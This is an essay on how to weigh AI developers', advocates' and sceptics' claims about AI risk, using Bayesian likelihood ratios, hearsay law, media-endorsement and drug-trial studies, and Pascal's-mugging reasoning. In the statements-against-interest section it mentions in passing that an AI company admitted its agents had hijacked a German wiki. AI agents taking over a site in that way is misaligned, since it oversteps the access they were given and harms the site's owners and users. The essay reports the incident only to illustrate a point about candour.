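Out of 1,000 such products, 100 are dangerous, and developers call 80 of those safe. The other 900 are safe, and developers call 855 of them safe. Of the 935 products called safe, 80, or 8.6%, are dangerous. Hearing "safe" lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to 8.6%, because the developer would probably have said it even if the product were dangerous.

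Developers call the remaining 20 dangerous products dangerous, along with 45 safe ones, so a warning raises the estimate to 20 out of 65, or about 31%. The estimate falls slightly 93.5% of the time and rises sharply 6.5% of the time, and its average across all cases is still 10%.

A developer's warning is much weaker evidence of danger if warnings also help to sell the product, as some critics say of AI. If developers gave warnings about 60% of dangerous products and 50% of safe ones, a warning would raise the estimate only to 11.8%. If a listener thinks it equally likely that warnings do and don't help sales, a warning raises the estimate to 13.9%, much nearer to 11.8% than to the 31% that would apply if they didn't. This is because developers who profit from warnings issue far more of them, so a warning is itself evidence that the developer profits from it.

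An advocate whose job depends on a product being dangerous is biased toward overstating the risk. If advocates call 95% of dangerous products and 80% of safe ones dangerous, an advocate's warning raises the estimated probability that a product is dangerous from 10% to only 11.7%.

| Statement | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
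| Developer says "safe" | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| Developer says "dangerous" | 20% | 5% | 4 | 30.8% |
| Developer says "dangerous", and warnings sell | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| Advocate says "dangerous" | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 11.7% |
| Advocate says "safe" | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 2.7% |

If the developer says "safe", the advocate says "dangerous" and neither has influenced the other, their likelihood ratios cancel and the estimate returns to 10%. They cancel exactly only because the invented figures are symmetrical.

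Many weak statements can add up to strong evidence, but only if the speakers reach their opinions separately. Ten independent developers who all said "safe" would lower the estimate to about 2%, and ten independent advocates who all said "dangerous" would raise it to 38%. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone who is as likely to echo another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true, and shows that such a person's agreement adds no evidence. If nine of the ten developers repeat what the first one says, the estimate stays at 8.6%.

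Likelihood ratios are hard to measure. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This suggests that a company's studies rarely go against it, but calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing which drugs were actually poor. AI developers' predictions can't be checked against a record of past AI catastrophes, so any likelihood ratio for a statement about extinction is partly a guess.

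### Full discounting returns the prior

If a speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is one and, as Hahn and colleagues point out, the statement should have no effect. The listener keeps the estimate they started with, called the *prior* (10% in the example). A listener who raises the estimate above that, thinking "they would say that, so it must be dangerous", is mistaken, because the company would also have said it about a safe product.

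A company's assurance that its product is safe would be evidence of danger only if companies were more likely to give such assurances when their products were dangerous than when they were safe. But a company with a safe product has every reason to say so, and even the cigarette companies would have called cigarettes harmless if that had been true. Likewise, a fundraiser's warning about AI is not evidence that AI is safe, though it may be worthless as evidence of danger.

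Newspaper readers seem to discount in roughly this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 US presidential campaigns to compare how a newspaper's readers planned to vote before and after it endorsed a candidate. The study estimated each newspaper's leaning from its owners and readers. According to Brown University (2011), the *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore, which was easy to predict, won over less than 1% of the newspaper's readers in 2000. The *Chicago Sun-Times* seemed slightly more likely to endorse Gore but chose George W. Bush, and about 3% of its readers switched to him. Endorsements from extremely biased newspapers had little or no influence, which suggests that readers ignored them rather than turning against the candidate.

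One exception is a reassurance so weak that it rightly increases suspicion. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students to rate a fictional applicant for a mathematics degree. Ratings fell when his mathematics teacher wrote only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met him once a term. The students expected the teacher to know whether the applicant was good at mathematics and to mention it if he was.

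An evasive answer suggests danger if the speaker is well informed, wants to reassure and is unwilling to lie. Suppose someone asks an AI company whether its model can help to make a biological weapon, and the company replies only that it obeys the law. The company has probably tested for this and would like to report a good result, so not reporting one is a bad sign. It is weaker evidence if the company's lawyers forbid staff to discuss such tests whatever the results.

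### Statements against interest

American courts normally exclude hearsay, evidence of what someone said outside the courtroom. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to their own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Because the rule concerns what the speaker believed, such a statement is better evidence that they were sincere than that they were right.

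In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He later refused to testify, so a federal agent told the court what he had said, and Williamson was convicted. The justices sent the case back to a lower court because the exception covers only the particular remarks that harm the speaker. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Blaming Williamson did Harris no harm and might even have shortened his sentence.

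Executives often combine remarks that may hurt their company with remarks that promote it. Dario Amodei may be hurting Anthropic when he says that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he is promoting it when he adds that Anthropic builds AI more responsibly than its rivals. Listeners should not find the claim about Anthropic more believable because it follows the warning.

Four of the justices went further and thought even Harris's confession should not count, because the police had caught him with the drugs and he lost little by admitting it. OpenAI's admission that its agents had hijacked a German wiki is weak evidence of candour for the same reason, since outside researchers had already revealed it. An admission is strong evidence of candour only if the speaker could have kept the fact hidden.

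Courts consider more than the speaker's motive when they assess a statement against interest. According to the North Dakota Courts, a federal amendment of December 2024 requires judges in criminal cases to consider both the circumstances in which the speaker made the statement and other evidence that bears on it.

### Objections to discounting

Many logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy to answer an argument by pointing to the speaker's motives. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes this view, which its title rejects. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, reports that specialists increasingly accept such replies as often legitimate. Such a reply is fair only when the listener has to take the speaker's word for something. Marc Andreessen argues that AI will not decide to kill people because it is not alive, and listeners can judge that argument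 without knowing what he invests in. But if a company reports that its unpublished tests found nothing alarming, its interests matter a great deal because outsiders have only its word.

Most expert arguments fall between these cases, because a layperson can follow some steps but not others. Even if every step is correct, a speaker with an interest may have left out evidence on the other side.

Doctors face this problem when they read about drug trials. Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues showed American physicians summaries of trials of three fictional drugs, varying both the quality of the trial and its source of funding (Medical Xpress, 2012). The physicians trusted trials less if industry had funded them, and the drop in trust was similar for good and bad trials. This concerned the researchers, who argued that a trial's quality should count for more than its funding (Petrie-Flom Center,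 2012). The editorial "Believe the data" also objected, but an NEJM commentary replied that past events had given doctors reason to be sceptical.

The doctors were probably right to discount even the good trials. Oostrom found that most of the sponsors' advantage comes from which trials are published, and a reader cannot detect that selection from the quality of a published trial. But sponsors have fewer ways to influence the result of a large, well-designed trial, so such a trial deserves a smaller discount than a poor one.

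A second complaint is that anyone can accuse anyone else of having an incentive. Goldman accepts that both experts in a dispute often have interests, and thinks a layperson can use this kind of evidence only when there is a real difference between the two experts. An accusation that fits every speaker is no reason to trust one over another. To discount one side more heavily, a critic needs evidence about how that side behaves, such as a measured funding effect or a private memo that contradicts a public statement.

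Competition between interested parties can give even a naive or poorly informed decision maker all the relevant information if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but it does not generally do so otherwise. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) showed this for parties who try to persuade with information that can be verified. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as requiring that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is.

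The AI debate meets that condition only in part. Campaigners would gladly publish evidence of danger, but much of it, such as unpublished test results, is inside the companies. Neither side can offer verifiable proof of whether a future system will kill everyone.

A larger stake does not necessarily mean a larger bias. The likelihood ratio depends on how much a speaker's statements vary with the truth, not directly on the amount of money involved. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents on a flat fee favoured their clients although they gained nothing by it. A company with billions at stake can be a reliable source if customers would soon discover a lie. If such companies called 97% of their safe products safe but only 10% of their dangerous ones, hearing one call its product safe would lower a 10% estimate of the chance that it is dangerous to 1.1%.

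Cigarette companies could give false reassurances without being quickly proved wrong, because lung cancer takes decades to develop. People who make claims about extinction have even less reason to fear being proved wrong. Nobody would survive to expose a false reassurance, and someone who predicts a catastrophe by 2100 will probably die before the prediction can be shown to be false.

Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field matters more than money, because outsiders find it harder to notice. Researchers who compete for funding, for example, may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence. A layperson who asks others in the field for a second opinion will then hear the same exaggeration.

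Finally, many sceptics have no stake in AI companies. Most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had nothing obvious to gain from their low estimates of extinction risk, and the academics in Katja Grace's 2023 survey were no more worried than the industry researchers. Someone who ignored every developer and investor would still hear low estimates from competent people. Seth Baum expected independent sceptics to be persuasive for this reason. Some of them have reputations or theories to defend, but so do some independent researchers who issue warnings. Adjusting for financial interests cannot settle a disagreement between people who have no money at stake.

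### Which side loses more

A wary listener uses the figures in the table, while a trusting one thinks that developers call only 20% of dangerous products safe and that advocates call only 20% of safe products dangerous. Both start from a prior of 10%.

| Statement | Trusting listener | Wary listener |
|---|---|---|
| Developer says "safe" | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Advocate says "dangerous" | 34.5% | 11.7% |

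Distrust raises the estimate by about 6 percentage points after a reassurance but lowers it by about 23 points after a warning. The wary listener still treats the two speakers equally, since distrust changes the odds by a factor of four in both cases. The estimate changes more after the warning because the prior was low. If both listeners had started at 90%, distrust would have changed the estimate by 23 points after the reassurance and only 6 after the warning.

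Someone who starts out thinking an AI catastrophe unlikely will therefore find that discounting both sides even-handedly mostly weakens the warnings. The prior needs care because it largely determines the listener's estimate once they have stopped trusting everyone. For a new drug, the listener can base the prior on the record of earlier drugs. Human extinction through AI has no such record, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, so most people have formed their prior by listening to experts, some of whom had interests of their own. Discounting those experts' latest statements does not remove their influence on the prior.

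People without a financial stake do not agree on a prior either. The academics' median estimate of 5% is about 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, although the two groups were not answering exactly the same question.

Readers should also discount a claim more heavily for its source's interests when it relies more on trust in that source. The general arguments that advanced AI might escape human control are public, and readers can assess them without trusting the people who make them. A company's assurance that a particular model is safe often depends on tests that only its staff have seen in full. But a researcher who says "I have worked on these systems and I am frightened" is also asking for trust, and the listener should discount that statement in the same way.

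### The size of a risk and the chance of reducing it

Suppose a listener accepts a company's estimate of a 1% risk of catastrophe, then raises it to 10% after correcting for the company's incentive to understate it. A campaigner then asks for a donation, and the listener wonders whether this is a Pascal's mugging. By Thornley's distinction, that depends on the chance that the donation prevents the catastrophe, not on the baseline risk of catastrophe.

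Suppose the donation would prevent one in a billion of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. With a baseline risk of 1%, it has a one in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With a risk of 10%, the chance is one in 10 billion. The donation is then ten times as valuable, but someone who refused to act on the first chance would probably refuse to act on the second. Even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, the chance would be only one in a billion.

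If the donation would instead prevent one in 10,000 such catastrophes, its chance of making the difference is one in a million at a baseline risk of 1% and one in 100,000 at 10%. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them. By that standard, the donation is not a Pascal's mugging even at the company's figure of 1%. Correcting the understatement does not change the answer in either example, because the answer depends on how much the donation could achieve.

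Thornley thinks individuals have a reasonable chance of making a difference, partly because most of his readers are within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak support, since many people are that close to a president and very few have changed a president's mind. Governments can reduce the risk far more than individuals can, so a high baseline risk is a better answer to someone who calls a proposed law a Pascal's mugging than to someone who says the same about a donation or a career.

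An attempt to reduce the risk can also increase it, as critics say of people who founded AI companies to make AI safer. A donor therefore has to subtract the chance that a project will cause a catastrophe from the chance that it will prevent one. The donor will often get both estimates from the organisation that wants the money, which has at least as much interest in exaggerating what it can achieve as in exaggerating the danger.
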